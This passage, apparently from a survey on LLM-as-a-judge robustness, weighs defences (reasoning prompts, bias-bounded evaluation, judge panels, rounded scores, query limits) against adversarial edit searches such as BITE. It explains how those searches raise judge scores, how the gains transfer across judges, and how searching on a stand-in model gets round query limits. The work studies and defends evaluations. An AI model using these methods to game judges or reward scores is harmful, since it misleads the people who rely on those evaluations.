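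Asking a judge to reason step by step costs less than either method. In Soumik's tests, it reduced the preference for Markdown over plain text (0 means no preference) from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. It also raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87% on a separate set of deliberately misleading pairs. Adding a rubric and judging each pair in both orders increased Claude's agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points, but its preference for Markdown was 0.73, slightly higher than with no defence. So a judge can agree more with people without becoming less sensitive to style. Reasoning also doesn't stop an adaptive search. BITE's judges wrote feedback before scoring, and the search still raised their scores.

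### Bias-bounded evaluation

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, offer a mathematical guarantee. The owner takes a fixed batch of answers, D, and makes a random change to one of them, such as a new format, which gives a slightly different batch, D′. Repeating this many times shows how much the judge's scores typically change. The method then pulls all the scores towards a central value and adds a little random noise. The final scores M satisfy

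$$\Pr\big(\lVert M(D)-M(D')\rVert>\tau\big)\le\delta$$

where τ is the largest acceptable change and δ is the chance of exceeding it. On Arena-Hard, with τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the final scores had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

The guarantee is weaker than the title suggests, because shrinking the scores is enough to satisfy it. The typical change must be below τ√(δ/2), about 0.035 points at these settings. If the judge's scores typically change by 0.5 points, the method must shrink them more than 14-fold, which reduces a two-point gap between answers to about 0.14. Shrinking every score by the same factor doesn't change their order, so an edited answer that had overtaken a better one would stay ahead. The noise can obscure that lead, but the theorem sets only an upper limit on the noise and doesn't require any.

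The guarantee also doesn't cover a search like BITE. Feuer and colleagues state that it holds on average, for one batch and one way of generating changes, and extends to unknown biases only if their effects are no larger than the measured ones. BITE looks for edits with unusually large effects, and a leaderboard entrant can apply them to every answer in the batch instead of just one. The method is better for measuring how much random formatting changes affect a benchmark's scores.

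### Judge panels

A panel averages the scores of several judges or takes a majority vote. This helps most when the judges make different mistakes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one dataset and beat it by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points on two others. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

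Other studies also found that LLM judges share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that the ten judges they studied provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. They suggest using a small set of trusted examples to measure the shared errors before choosing a voting method. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families doesn't make errors independent when the judges share a prompt.

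None of these tests included edits designed to raise scores, and a panel could do better against those. BITE's answers transferred poorly between judges, and 31% to 61% of the gain from Kaneko's search carried over to other reviewers. At those rates, an author who optimised an abstract for one of three reviewers would keep about 54% to 74% of the gain if the conference averaged all three scores. That protection depends on the author having access to only one reviewer. An author who could query the whole panel would search for edits that raise its average score, and nobody appears to have measured how far it would rise.

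### Coarser scores and query limits

Rounding scores hides small gains from a search. It can also make the judge less accurate. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten judges rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. After conversion to a seven-point range, the average error was 0.55 points with two seven-step scales and 0.44 with finer ones. Some of the extra error is unavoidable, because a whole number can't match an average human rating of 4.4. An owner can avoid this loss of accuracy by keeping the fine scores for internal use and giving outsiders only rounded ones.

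BITE did well even with coarse feedback in AlpacaEval's pairwise format, which has only three possible scores. It gained a smaller share of the available points there than in pointwise judging, but the task also changed, so coarseness may not be the reason. A proper test would run the same pointwise search with scores rounded to different degrees.

A query limit affects some attacks much more than others. Kaneko's search uses eight queries per candidate, so a limit of 25 would allow only three candidates instead of the usual 256. BITE needs just 26 scores. A single rewrite for clarity, made without feedback from the judge, gained about half as much as BITE in pointwise judging, although some of that gain may reflect better writing. An author can also run the search on another model and submit only the result. A limit on the official judge therefore gives the most protection when its owner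 has not released a version that behaves like it.
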